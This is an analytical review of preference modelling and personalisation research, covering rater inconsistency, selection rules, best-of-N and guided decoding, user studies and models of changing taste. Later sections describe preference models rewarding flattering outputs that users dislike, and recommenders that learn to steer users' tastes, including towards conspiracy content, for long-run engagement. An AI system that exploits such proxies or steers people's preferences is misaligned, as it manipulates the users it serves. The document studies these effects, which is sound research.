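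The range of 68 to 80 percent assumes that the person's preferences did not change in three days and that their second answer did not depend on remembering the first. The formula also allows only two answers, but participants could choose "about the same". All 75 pairs had a preferred side the first time, so a tie the second time counted as a mismatch. If, for example, eight of the 24 mismatches were ties, self-agreement on the other 67 pairs would be 76 percent, and the ceiling would lie between 76 and 86 percent.

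The sample is also small. The standard error of the 68 percent figure is about five points, or more if some of the ten people were much more consistent than others. Allowing two standard errors in each direction would widen the range for the ceiling to between 57 and 88 percent.

People were more consistent when they had a strong preference. When participants had called an answer "much better", they chose the same side again in 34 of 46 cases (73.9 percent), compared with 17 of 29 (58.6 percent) for "slightly better". The difference is in the expected direction, but with so few cases it could be due to chance.

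The researchers tested their reward model only on "much better" judgements. The model combines 12 features of the two answers, including how relevant the stored information is, and it predicted 72.8 percent of 291 choices by people left out of its training. The formula gives a ceiling of 74 to 85 percent for such pairs, though it is less exact here because people's first judgements determined which pairs were included. The model could therefore be anywhere from about 1 to 12 points below its limit. A general-purpose language model scored 59.6 percent on the same pairs, so about 13 points of its errors were avoidable.

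### Whether an inconsistent answer is a preference

The ceiling calculation assumes that the rater has a fixed tendency to prefer one item. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many answers used to train reward models don't reflect any such tendency. They draw on survey research going back to the 1960s, which found that people often gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart.

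A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no preference and responds only because the task requires it. People form a constructed preference on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind, so it may differ next time. A measurement artefact comes from a fault in the task or from careless reading. The remaining answers express genuine preferences, though some are still unsettled.

Ghafouri and colleagues propose four checks to tell these apart: repeating a question later, rewording it, reversing the order of the options, and asking about related items. None of the checks would detect a rater who consistently takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" when the researchers meant "informative".

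They applied the repetition check to PRISM and found 44 cases in which a person scored the same response to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as an unsettled genuine preference. One person gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps finding it balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other.

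These proportions cover only inconsistent answers, so they don't measure how common non-attitudes are in PRISM as a whole. The researchers also classified the cases by judgement, partly by whether a stable preference about the content seemed plausible, so it is unsurprising that every inconsistent score for a greeting counted as a non-attitude. PRISM participants often scored several responses together, so the same greeting might have been given 10 beside better replies and 100 beside worse ones.

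The rewording check used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful it would be to answer various requests, from 0 to 100. For three pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent, a person's two ratings were within 15 points of each other 71 percent of the time, but more than 30 points apart 17 percent of the time. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls 100 and a differently worded version 0.

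The less consistent half of the annotators also rated requests as less harmful than the more consistent half did, by 13.2 points on average. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6 percent of requests. Ordinary noise models assume that errors cancel out across many raters, which wouldn't happen if less consistent raters tended to give lower ratings.

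Some of this pattern has a simpler explanation, which is that a person who rates nearly everything between 90 and 100 has no room to be inconsistent by 15 points. Raters with very high averages will therefore look consistent whether or not they are paying attention. Removing annotators at random would also flip some close verdicts, so the 18.6 percent is informative only to the extent that it exceeds the share that random removal would flip. The result shows that the labels depend on who is included, but not which set of labels is more accurate. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

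A common reply is that inconsistent answers can still be useful. Someone who chooses A over B 75 percent of the time has a weak preference for A, which the Bradley-Terry model can represent as a score difference of 1.1. If asked twice, that person would give the same answer only 62.5 percent of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on such choices can be defensible, but they object that the model can't distinguish a weak preference from no preference, or from a tendency to choose differently when the wording changes.

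The 68 percent self-agreement in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* could come from weak preferences on every pair, or from firm preferences on 36 percent of pairs and none on the rest. Asking a third time wouldn't distinguish these cases, because all three answers would match 52 percent of the time in both. With five answers, all would match for 33 percent of pairs in the first case and 40 percent in the second. Detecting that difference would require many pairs, and by the fifth round people may be too tired to answer carefully.

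### How much of the low accuracy noise can explain

On PRISM, Lee and colleagues' population model was right about 60 percent of the time and their personal model about 62 percent. These results look better against a ceiling of 68 to 80 percent than against 100, but that ceiling comes from the memory study, which used a different task and selected pairs in which stored information had substantially changed the answer. Raters' consistency may have been higher or lower on Lee and colleagues' PRISM pairs, which leave out many close calls.

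If PRISM raters chose their usual favourite 80 percent of the time on every pair, the personal model's 62 percent accuracy would mean that it identified that favourite in about 70 percent of pairs. Noise in the raters' choices would then account for much of the model's error, but the model would still pick the wrong favourite in about 30 percent of pairs.

Noise in the test answers explains less of the small difference between the two models. Under the same assumption, the 1.7-point gap in accuracy means that the personal model identifies the item a rater usually prefers 2.8 points more often. If raters instead had firm preferences on 36 percent of pairs and none on the rest, the personal model would be 4.7 points more accurate on the firm pairs. Personal information provides a modest benefit under either assumption.

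Noise also affects what the personal model can learn. If a new rater makes nine comparisons and has an 80 percent chance of making their usual choice each time, about two of the nine answers would differ from their usual choices.

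## Choosing by predicted approval: the arithmetic and the tests

Even when a system has only nine answers from a reader, and two of them are unrepresentative, it still has to show that reader something. Its model gives every unread essay a predicted score and, if the fit was Bayesian, a standard deviation for that prediction. Four common rules turn these numbers into a choice:

- Greedy selection shows the essay with the highest predicted score.
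- Optimistic selection, also called the upper confidence bound rule, adds a margin for uncertainty, such as one standard deviation, and shows the essay with the highest total.
- Thompson sampling draws one set of rater weights at random from the distribution that the ratings support, then shows the best essay under those weights.
- Uncertainty sampling asks about the essay whose score is hardest to predict.

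Suppose three essays remain, and the errors in their predictions are independent:

| Unread essay | Predicted score | Standard deviation | Score with margin | Chance that Thompson sampling shows it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 4.0 | 0.3 | 4.3 | 53% |
| History | 3.8 | 0.8 | 4.6 | 38% |
| Satire | 2.5 | 1.2 | 3.7 | 8% |

Greedy selection shows the travel essay, optimistic selection the history essay and uncertainty sampling the satire. Showing history instead of travel lowers the expected rating by 0.2 stars, but the reader's response helps establish whether history essays deserve a 4.6 or a 3.0, which improves later choices. If the reader dislikes the essay, both the prediction and the uncertainty for similar essays fall, and the margin no longer puts them first. Showing the satire lowers the expected rating by 1.5 stars, which may be acceptable in a sign-up questionnaire, where people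 expect to see things they won't like, but is a large loss in a daily feed.

Greedy selection gathers information about history essays only incidentally, but it is the easiest rule to run, and large services use something close to it. According to Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system*, a lightweight model picks roughly 10 to 100 short videos for a user, which the system then scores and ranks.

### What one answer can teach

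If a model gives each of two items a 50 percent chance of being chosen, the answer carries 1 bit of information, as much as a fair coin toss. If the model gives one item a 95 percent chance, the answer carries 0.29 bits on average:

−0.95 × log₂(0.95) − 0.05 × log₂(0.05) = 0.29

Ten yes-or-no questions can distinguish at most 1,024 kinds of reader, and only if both answers to each question are equally likely. When one answer to each question is already predicted with 95% probability, the ten answers together provide only about enough information to distinguish seven kinds.

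These figures measure how unpredictable the answer is, including unpredictability unrelated to taste. If a reader makes their usual choice only 80 percent of the time, even a perfectly balanced question gives at most 0.28 bits about which item they usually prefer. If they like the two items equally, it gives none. A system that always asks about the pair closest to 50-50 can waste questions on ties. Scholar Inbox runs a similar risk when it asks new users about papers near the line between predicted likes and dislikes.

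PReF, by Shenfeld and colleagues, avoids this problem by choosing questions based on how uncertain the rater weights are. If every plausible set of weights predicts a tie, it chooses a different question.

### From accuracy to benefit

Held-out accuracy is a share of comparisons, but what matters to the reader is how good the chosen essay is. Converting one into the other requires an assumption about how scores vary. The simplest is that predicted scores and true liking follow a joint bell curve across essays, with correlation r. The gap between two essays' predictions then has the same correlation with the gap in liking, and the chance that both gaps point the same way is:

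pairwise accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

An accuracy of 65 percent therefore corresponds to an r of 0.45. The highest of ten predictions lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of a hundred lies 2.51 above it. The true liking for the chosen essay is r times as far above its own mean:

| Pairwise accuracy | Correlation r | Gain from best-of-10 | Gain from best-of-100 |
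|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| 60% | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| 65% | 0.45 | 0.70 | 1.14 |
| 70% | 0.59 | 0.90 | 1.47 |
| 80% | 0.81 | 1.24 | 2.03 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.54 | 2.51 |

The gains are in standard deviations of true liking, relative to an essay picked at random. If a reader's average is 3 stars and the standard deviation is 0.7, a model with 65 percent accuracy choosing from a hundred essays would pick one worth about 3.8 stars, while a perfect model would pick one worth 4.8. For any number of candidates, the model achieves a fraction r of the perfect model's gain.

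This makes small differences in accuracy look more important. On PRISM, Lee and colleagues' personal model raised accuracy from 60.1 to 61.8 percent. Under the formula, r rises from 0.31 to 0.36, which increases the benefit of selecting among any number of responses by about a sixth.

The conversion is rough. Raters answer inconsistently, which lowers measured accuracy, so the formula underestimates the correlation with their average liking. Leaving close calls out of the test, as Lee and colleagues did, raises measured accuracy and leads to an overestimate. The formula also assumes that the candidates resemble the items in the test.

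*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) reports that reward models trained to predict people's ratings of personalised answers reached a rank correlation of about 0.3 with those ratings, about the same as the better general-purpose language models used as judges. Under the bell-curve assumption, this corresponds to 60 percent accuracy and a best-of-10 gain of about half a standard deviation. The ratings came from trained annotators, who agreed only moderately with one another, rather than from the users the answers were personalised for.

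### Why the winner disappoints

The essay with the highest prediction is usually worse than predicted, even if the predictions are right on average. Suppose each prediction equals the reader's true liking plus independent noise, and the correlation r between predictions and true liking is 0.5. If true liking has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the noise must have a variance of 3, which gives the predictions a standard deviation of 2. The highest of a hundred predictions then averages 2 × 2.51 = 5.0, but the reader's true liking for that essay averages only 0.5 × 2.51 = 1.25. The essay is somewhat better than average, and its prediction has an unusually large error in its favour.

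Shrinkage corrects this by multiplying every prediction by r², which is 0.25 here, so the 5.0 becomes 1.25. Ridge regression shrinks predictions this way if its penalty matches the true noise and the true spread of the weights.

Shrinkage can change the order of predictions when some are noisier than others, but not when all are equally noisy. For example, an essay with a prediction of 4 and a noise variance of 3 shrinks to 1, which puts it behind an essay with a prediction of 2 and a noise variance of 0.5, which shrinks to 1.33. Optimistic selection instead moves uncertain essays up the order, which yields more information but also more disappointments.

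Shrinkage works only if the errors fit the model's assumptions. Suppose one candidate in a thousand contains a kind of flattery that the reader hates but the preference model rates above everything else. Such an essay is worth −2 to the reader, and the system picks it whenever it is among the candidates. The other essays behave as before. Best-of-10 then gains 0.74 on average and best-of-100 gains 0.94. Best-of-1,000 includes at least one flattering essay 63 percent of the time, so its average result is −0.67, worse than showing an essay at random. The winner's predicted score still rises as the number of candidates grows. The problem is worse with a generator than with a fixed catalogue, because a generator can keep producing candidates until one triggers an error.

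### Guiding a generator

Reward-guided decoding uses a preference model to choose each token (a word or part of a word) as the text is written, so the language model doesn't have to write many complete drafts first. The language model proposes several possible next tokens. For each one, the system multiplies the preference model's score by a weight and adds the result to the logarithm of the token's probability. It then continues with the token that has the highest total.

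Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, tested whether accurate reward models are good at this job. They first measured how often the combined score ranked a person's preferred response above the rejected one. On TL;DR, they ranked eight reward models by this measure and by their accuracy when used alone. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was between 0.08 and 0.31, depending on the size of the generator (1 means the rankings match and 0 means they are unrelated).

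LoRe's accuracy fell only from 83 percent alone to 81 percent in combination. Using a separate small network for each user, accuracy fell from 77 percent to between 50 and 55 percent, below the 62 to 65 percent that the generators' own probabilities achieved without guidance. A correlation of this size from only eight methods is very imprecise, and the true relationship could be moderate. The failures may occur because these reward models learn to score finished responses, while guided decoding needs scores for fragments, although GenARM, which was designed to score fragments, did no better.

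The researchers then looked at the text that guided models wrote. They built a dataset, Pref-LaMP, from researchers' abstracts and titles, had a model write a title for each abstract, and measured how many words it shared with the author's own title. These are the results for a generator with 7 billion parameters:

| Method | Accuracy of the reward model | Word overlap with the author's title (0–100) |
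|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | none used | 45.5 |
| Population reward model | 85.0% | 46.0 |
| LoRe | 65.6% | 46.0 |
| LoRe, trained in alternating steps | 85.0% | 41.1 |
| GenARM | 83.9% | 45.2 |
| Similar past examples in the prompt | none used | 48.9 |

A 19-point gap in accuracy between the population model and LoRe did not affect the titles. Putting eight of the author's past examples in the prompt worked better than any reward model, but only in generators with at least 3 billion parameters. In the smallest generator, with 0.5 billion, the examples slightly reduced the overlap.

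The accuracy figures probably have little to do with personal taste. The rejected title in each pair came from another paper on a similar topic, so a model could often pick the author's title by checking which one matched the abstract. This would explain how a population model reached 85 percent. Overlap with an author's title is also an imperfect measure of liking, since an author might prefer a title they didn't think of.

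Rezk and colleagues also show that evaluating guided text with the reward model that guided it is misleading. GenARM's guided titles scored higher than the unguided ones on its own reward model 99.8 percent of the time with the largest generator, although they overlapped slightly less with the authors' titles. Earlier research on guided decoding often used this kind of evaluation.

### Picking the best of 64 drafts

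Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, tested best-of-N directly. A language model wrote 64 candidates for each request, with information about the user in its prompt. The tasks included headlines, tweets, answers to questions and explanations of recommendations. The researchers found the candidate that overlapped most with a reference text for each request, and used that overlap as the upper limit for any selection method.

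The best of four general reward models achieved at most 23 percent of the possible gain on any dataset, and less than 12 percent on eight of the nine. On the three question-answering datasets, its choice was no better than a random draft. Under the bell-curve assumption, 23 percent of the possible gain corresponds to a correlation of 0.23, or a pairwise accuracy of 57 percent.

Ma, Zhang and Zhao then trained a small ranking network on candidates from the same generator. It uses the generator's internal numbers for the request, the user's profile and the candidate to predict the overlap. The largest version, with 30 million parameters, achieved 12 to 66 percent of the possible gain, depending on the dataset, compared with 22 to 70 percent for an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained for the same task. The small network's results generally improved with more candidates, while those of the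 general reward models mostly stayed flat or got worse.

The network's advantage comes partly from training on the measure used in the test. It also chose better than the general models on a second measure of overlap, which it had not trained on. But the two measures ranked the same candidate first in only 12 to 37 percent of cases, so much of the apparent upper limit may be luck in word choice. The reference texts for the question-answering datasets came from Personalized RewardBench and were written by a language model. The researchers did not test whether people liked the selected texts.

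On the explanation datasets, they compared their network with PReF, PAL, LoRe, VPL and GPO. They then replaced each user's fitted parameters or past examples with somebody else's. This changed the average overlap, which ranged from about 0.15 to 0.27, by at most 0.0008 for any trained method, so the personal part of these preference models added almost nothing to selection. They think this is because the user's profile was already in the generator's prompt, so all 64 candidates were personalised and only general matching remained. A handful of examples per user may also have been too few for the methods to learn anything personal.

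### Whether people prefer the chosen answer

Shenfeld and colleagues tested PReF on 28 volunteers, mostly graduate students and postdoctoral researchers in science and engineering. Each volunteer made 15 comparisons to fit their rater weights and 15 more to test the result. Volunteers did not know when the test began. For each test comparison, GPT-4o wrote an answer and then many revisions in different styles, such as formal and humorous. The system picked the revision with the highest score for that volunteer and showed it beside the original.

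Volunteers preferred the personalised answer 67 percent of the time, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 57 to 77 percent. Some chose it almost every time, while others showed little preference. With simulated raters on the same kind of data, PReF won 83 percent of the time after ten answers and 85 percent after twenty, so the simulation overstated the benefit for people.

The trial doesn't establish that the personal weights caused the preference. Every personalised answer was a revision and every alternative was an unrevised first draft, so volunteers may have preferred the revisions because revising improved the answers for everyone. Showing each volunteer a revision picked with someone else's weights would have tested this. Still, the trial is rare evidence that selection based on 15 comparisons can produce text that real people prefer.

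A much larger test used a model in place of the users. *UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026) took 1,000 requests from the logs of a Chinese AI assistant and had seven language models answer each one with and without a profile of the user. The profile covered age, region, education, stage of life, type of device, how much the person used AI and how they usually gave feedback. A reward model trained on users' choices then compared the two answers. On a separate set of 800 real choices, the reward model was right 82 percent of the time when it had the profile, about the same as human annotators.

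The judge preferred the personalised answer only 45.2 percent of the time overall, but the result depended on the type of user:

| How the user gives feedback | Personalised answer preferred |
|---|---|
| Expressive | 62.8% |
| Critical | 61.3% |
| Lenient | 43.9% |
| Silent | 39.5% |
| Light (occasional) | 38.1% |

Silent and light users made up 65.6 percent of the sample, which is why the overall figure is below half. The profile helped most when the assistant had no earlier conversation to learn from. Personalised answers then roughly broke even, at 50.2 percent, compared with 41.2 percent when the assistant could read earlier messages. Models that shortened their answers most when given a profile also lost most often, so some of the harm may come from leaving things out.

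Hong and colleagues gave the assistants a general description of each person and no ratings of earlier answers, so we can't infer from the result how a model fitted to someone's scores would do. The result still illustrates why an average can mislead. A company that tested personalisation on its most vocal users would conclude that it works, but the less vocal majority might get worse answers.

### Whether people can tell a good ranking from a bad one

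People could abandon bad rankings if they could recognise one that served them well. *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms* (Schleef, 2026) used lotteries to test whether they can. Each of 284 participants stated the smallest sure payment they would accept instead of an even chance of $10 or nothing. A formula estimated their attitude to risk from this one answer, and an algorithm used the estimate to rank 20 lotteries and display the top ten.

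Participants made ten choices from lists ranked only by how much they were predicted to like each lottery, and another ten from lists that also favoured lotteries that were cheap for the platform to provide. The two rankings were labelled only "Algorithm 1" and "Algorithm 2". When the ranking also favoured cheap lotteries, participants chose lotteries worth $0.70 less on average. They took the top lottery in 21.3 percent of rounds, compared with 44.6 percent when the ranking used predicted liking alone.

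Even in the second case, participants passed over the predicted favourite more than half the time. A single answer may have been a poor measure of their attitude to risk, or their choices may have been inconsistent. Schleef also estimates that the platform's version reduced the value of each choice by $0.57, judged by the participant's own standards. That estimate relies on the same one-answer model as the rankings, while the $0.70 is the difference in expected winnings and doesn't depend on the model.

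Participants could then spend up to $1 to change the odds of getting either algorithm for ten more rounds. They paid $0.14 on average towards the one that served them better, but the amount was almost unrelated to how much they had gained from it. Their gains, the time they saved and the order of the algorithms explained about 3 percent of the variation in what they paid. The price was also so high that nobody should have paid anything if they cared only about winnings. Participants had clearly reacted to the difference between the algorithms, since they searched further down the worse lists, but they could not put a sensible value on it. Valuing the difference would probably be harder with essays, where nobody can calculate the expected value.

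### Image generators that learn a style

Some image generators ask users to choose between pairs of pictures, then adjust the style of later images to match their choices. Midjourney's *Profiles and Moodboards* gives the company's own figures for how many ratings this takes. A user needs 40 to start, the profile should be "fairly stable" by 200, and 2,000 will still improve it. The announcement includes no measure of how well the images match users' tastes. A stable profile can still be wrong, for example if the pairs never differ in something the user cares about.

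The pseudonymous writer Gwern reported in an online comment that he had rated 5,445 image pairs in about a week. The personalisation visibly reduced Midjourney's default look, but ratings beyond roughly the first 400 seemed to add very little. Gwern blamed the choice of pairs. When someone picks a De Stijl painting over a photograph of a swimsuit model, the system can't determine whether they disliked the medium, the subject or the colours. Pairs that differ only in style would be more informative. Gwern also argued that a good model should by then have predicted more than 95 percent of the choices, which would make most of the questions nearly worthless by the calculation in bits.

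Gwern guessed that 50 well-chosen comparisons might do better than the 1,500 or more that Midjourney's system used, a thirtyfold reduction. In PReF, the measured reduction was less than threefold, though its random pairs already contrasted in style. Another user replied to Gwern that about 2,000 mostly poor pairs had still captured some of their main tastes. Neither user compared the results with images made from someone else's profile.

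Gwern also proposed training generators to produce the best single image in a batch, instead of images that win more than half of random comparisons. These goals can conflict. Suppose one generator's images have an average value of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while another's have an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The second generator wins about 67 percent of random comparisons. Now suppose a preference model picks the image it rates highest from ten by each generator. If its ratings have a correlation of 0.45 with the value of the first generator's images, and its errors are equally large for both generators, the picked images have an average value of about 0.7 for either generator. With a hundred images, the average is 1.1 for the first generator and 0.8 for the second. A service that filters many candidates should therefore value variety more than a service that shows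 the first result.

Niji Journey's *Introducing Personalization!* (2024) describes an informal test by the makers of an anime image generator. Participants rated pairs of images. The company then generated images in each person's style, shuffled them together and asked participants to pick their favourites. The company says they always picked images in their own style. This is a better test than counting ratings, because it measures what people like when they don't know which images the system made for them. But the announcement doesn't give the number of participants or images, so readers can't work out how likely the result was by chance.

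In an earlier trial, the company invited ten people to give about 10,000 ratings each, and three of the resulting styles were identical. The organiser then admitted doing the task three times because two people hadn't come. This shows that one person's ratings can produce the same style repeatedly, which wouldn't happen if the choices were mostly noise. It doesn't show that the person liked the style. Each style also took about 10,000 ratings, while the company's current minimum is 200.

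### Surveying a few people and predicting everyone's answers

Large video services have billions of clicks but few ratings, so they survey a small share of viewers and train a model to predict how everyone else would answer. In an older post about its recommendation system, YouTube says it asks viewers to rate videos from one to five stars and counts only time spent on videos rated four or five as "valued watchtime". The company checks its model's predictions against survey answers it kept out of the training, but the post doesn't report how accurate they are. A more recent page, YouTube's *Recommendations*, still lists satisfaction surveys among the signals the system uses.

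*Retentive Relevance* (2025) describes a similar model in the final ranking stage of a social media platform. In large randomised tests, the model increased engagement and the share of users who returned, and reduced exposure to low-quality content.

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey that asks randomly chosen Facebook viewers how well a video matches their interests, on a scale of one to five. Facebook converts each answer to yes or no. A small additional model predicts this answer from the main system's existing predictions, such as the chance that the person will like or share the video. The ranking formula then modestly boosts videos with high predicted interest and demotes those with low predicted interest.

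Meta reports that accuracy rose from 59.5 percent with its earlier rule of thumb to 71.5 percent with the new model. It also reports that 63.2 percent of the videos the new model marked as matches were real matches, and that the model found 66.1 percent of all matches. The new model's three figures imply that only about 39 percent of the answers were positive, so always predicting "no" would have been right about 61 percent of the time. That is slightly more accurate than the old rule and about ten points less accurate than the new model, so the improvement is smaller than it looks.

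The company also ran a randomised test on more than 10 million users. It reports 5.4 percent more high survey ratings, 6.8 percent fewer low ones and 5.2 percent more engagement, but gives no margins of error. Unlike the accuracy figures, these results measure what happened when the predictions changed what people saw. Higher ratings could mean the system found videos closer to people's existing interests, or that people came to like more of what it showed them.

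## Mathematical models and simulations of changing taste

A simulation can distinguish between the two explanations of Meta's higher survey ratings, because the researcher knows the simulated rater's taste at every step. But the researcher also has to choose the rule for how that taste changes, and that choice often determines the result.

### A loop with fixed taste

Suppose a reader's true average rating is 3.8 for history essays and 3.5 for travel essays, and single ratings scatter around those averages with a standard deviation of 0.8. The system collects one rating of each kind, then always shows the kind with the higher average so far. About one time in six, the first history rating is 3.0 or lower. If the travel average stays above that score, the system never shows a history essay again, so it never corrects the error. The reader then sees essays they rate 0.3 stars lower, on average,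 than the history essays they would have seen. The system's predictions still look accurate because it only checks them on travel essays.

The same process can make people with different tastes appear to have similar ones. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* gives a toy example with two film viewers. A recommender trained on the results of its own selections wrongly predicts the same preferences for both viewers and starts recommending the same films to them. A recommender that picks films at random avoids this error.

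### When each showing changes the taste

Suppose a reader's taste changes with what they are shown. On a scale from 0 to 1, they like travel essays at 0.52 and history essays at 0.50, and each essay shown raises the liking for its kind by 5 percent of the remaining distance to 1. Greedy selection shows a travel essay because the reader likes travel more. This raises the liking for travel to 0.544, so it shows another. After twenty showings, the liking for travel is 1 − 0.48 × 0.95²⁰, or about 0.83, while the liking for history is still 0.50. If history had started at 0.54, the same rule would have shown only history essays and raised the liking for history instead.

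Exploration can correct a wrong estimate of the reader's taste, but it doesn't restore the taste they started with. In the fixed-taste loop, a few more history essays would reveal that the reader prefers them. In this loop, the reader has come to prefer travel by the end, and switching to history would lower their ratings.

If the recommender stays the same but each showing instead lowers the reader's liking for that kind of essay by 5 percent, because the reader gets bored, the lock-in disappears. The first travel essay lowers the liking for travel to 0.494, just below history. The recommender then shows a history essay, which puts travel ahead again, and the two kinds alternate. After twenty showings, the liking is 0.31 for travel and 0.30 for history.

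*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* analyses a mathematical model in which a user's interest in an item rises if they click on it when it is shown and falls if they don't. If both steps are the same size, interest in an item that the user clicks 60 percent of the time rises by an average of 0.2 steps per showing, which makes the next click more likely. Interest in an item that the user clicks 40 percent of the time falls at the same rate. The paper calls interest degenerate if it moves without limit from its starting point, and proves conditions under which this happens.

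The paper also ranks five recommenders by how quickly interests degenerate, and examines the effects of noise and a growing supply of items. The choice of recommender therefore affects the speed, but the tendency to degenerate comes from the click rule, which the researchers chose without fitting it to people's behaviour. In a version where interest is bounded, it doesn't degenerate. *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2021) likewise assumes that users' tastes reinforce themselves, and studies what happens when a matrix-factorisation recommender serves those users.

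### Three effects from psychology

Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022) object in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* that unlimited interest in one kind of content is implausible. They propose basing models on effects that psychologists have measured, and give formulas for three.

Mere exposure is the tendency to like things more as they become familiar. In the formula, the rater's taste and each item are lists of numbers, and each showing moves the taste a fixed fraction γ of the way towards the item:

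new taste = old taste + γ × (item − old taste)

If travel is (1, 0), history is (0, 1), the reader's taste is (0.52, 0.50) and γ is 0.05, twenty travel essays change the taste to (0.83, 0.18). The liking for travel matches the earlier example, but the liking for history has fallen from 0.50 to 0.18, although the reader saw no history essays, because each travel essay moves both numbers towards (1, 0). The finding that people come to like familiar things doesn't establish whether they also come to like unfamiliar things less.

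Operant conditioning is learning from reward and disappointment. In this model, a rater's taste moves towards an item they enjoyed more than their recent average and away from one they enjoyed less, and it moves further when the difference is larger. For example, if a reader's recent ratings average 4 and they rate an essay 3, their taste moves away from that essay.

Hedonic adaptation is the tendency for changes in enjoyment to fade. The formula moves taste back towards a fixed personal baseline, regardless of what the system shows. If the reader's baseline liking for travel is 0.52 and each step closes 5 percent of the remaining gap, a liking of 0.83 falls to 0.63 after twenty steps if nothing else affects it.

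Curmei and colleagues collect the following measurements from earlier experiments:

| Effect | What people judged | Change in reported liking |
|---|---|---|
| Mere exposure | Proportions of fictitious products | +0.2 points per exposure on a 7-point scale |
| Mere exposure, when the display drew attention to the unfamiliarity | Proportions of fictitious products | +0.03 points per exposure on a 7-point scale |
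| Hedonic adaptation | A sticker on an everyday object, over three days | −4.5 points out of 100 |
| Hedonic adaptation | An image, over six 10-second viewings | −1.75 to −7.75 points out of 100 |
| Hedonic adaptation | A song, from 10 seconds in to one minute in | −15 points out of 100 |
| Hedonic adaptation | Paintings, over three 15-second viewings | About −12 points out of 100 |

We can use the two exposure figures to set the step size in the travel example. If the first showing raised liking by the same share of the scale as in the experiments, twenty showings would raise liking for travel from 0.52 to 0.89 at the higher rate and to 0.61 at the lower one. These rates come from glances at product shapes, so even the range may not apply to essays. The declines are also hard to apply, because the experiments behind them don't measure lasting taste. Someone who enjoys a song less after a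 minute may like its genre as much as before.

In simulations with the mere-exposure formula, greedy selection led the user's taste to settle on one item that the system showed repeatedly. With random selection, the user's taste fluctuated around the middle of the range. Operant conditioning produced cycles. The user's liking for one kind of item rose until their expectations caught up, then a small disappointment started a decline that ended in indifference, and eventually another kind of item replaced it. The patterns were similar when the recommender knew the user's exact taste, so estimation errors didn't cause them.

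Curmei and colleagues found no evidence of such cycles in the psychological literature and suggest that their formula may be flawed. They also say they did not test the three models on data from a working service.

In one simulation, they built a recommender that shows only items lying in the direction in which the user's estimated taste has just moved. Under mere exposure, it achieved higher average ratings and more varied consumption than a standard rule that trades the two off optimally when taste is fixed. It did so by pushing the user's taste in circles. A service that monitored only ratings and variety, two common measures of success, would count this as an improvement.

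### Drift and steering

A recommender can also learn to change people's tastes without anyone designing it to. Suppose it chooses two essays to show a reader, aiming for the highest total rating. Two travel essays would get 0.6 each, for a total of 1.2. A first history essay would get only 0.4, but it would give the reader a taste for history, so a second would get 0.9, for a total of 1.3. One essay of each kind would total 1.0 in either order.

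A system that maximises only the next rating picks travel. It may still change the reader's taste, as in the earlier examples, but this is drift because the change has no influence on what the system picks. A system trained to maximise the total picks history, because the change in the reader makes the second rating higher. This is steering, and it requires only a training goal that counts later ratings, not an instruction to influence anyone. Steering isn't always harmful. A teacher makes the same calculation when assigning a difficult book because the next one will be more rewarding.

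A possible remedy is to train systems only on immediate ratings. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give examples in which this works and others in which it backfires. In one example, Bob dislikes conspiracy content and would value his first exposure at −100, but it would turn him into a believer who values each later one at +100. The total value of exposing him is positive only if the system counts at least three steps, so a one-step system does not show him the content.

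Clickbait, by contrast, attracts more engagement now but makes users distrust later recommendations, so a system that optimizes only for the next step always chooses it, while one with a longer horizon may not. Carroll and colleagues also prove that long horizons can create an incentive to steer users' tastes. In a simplified setting where a person's taste can change only once, a sufficiently long horizon makes the change optimal whenever the new taste allows a higher long-run average reward than the old one.

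### Estimating and penalising a shift

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* proposes a way to check whether a new recommender would steer people's tastes before a service deploys it. A neural network uses records of what the old system showed each person and what they chose to predict their taste at the next step. Because nobody can observe taste directly, the network is trained to predict choices, using an assumed formula that relates taste to choice. Running the network forward simulates how the same people's tastes would develop under the new recommender.

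The method then values each recommendation by three versions of the person's taste: their taste at the time, the taste they started with, and the taste they would have developed from random recommendations, which stand in for having no recommender. A penalised recommender is trained on the sum of the three values, so it gains less from changing a person in ways their earlier self would dislike.

The researchers tested this on simulated users over ten steps, with access to the users' true tastes:

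| Recommender | Value by current taste (engagement) | Value by initial taste | Value by taste under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term system achieved 31 percent more engagement than the one-step system, but its choices had a slightly negative value when judged by the users' initial tastes. Adding the penalty made this value positive but reduced engagement by 30 percent, to below the one-step system's level. A company paid by engagement might not consider this a small loss. The sum of the three values rose from 6.33 to 16.05, but the penalised system was trained to increase this sum, so some improvement was almost guaranteed.

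In a more demanding test, the recommenders trained only on the network's simulated users. The penalised system still reached a true sum of 15.52, compared with 3.36 without the penalty. The network's estimates ranked the two systems correctly but put the unpenalised system's sum at 7.17, more than twice the true figure.

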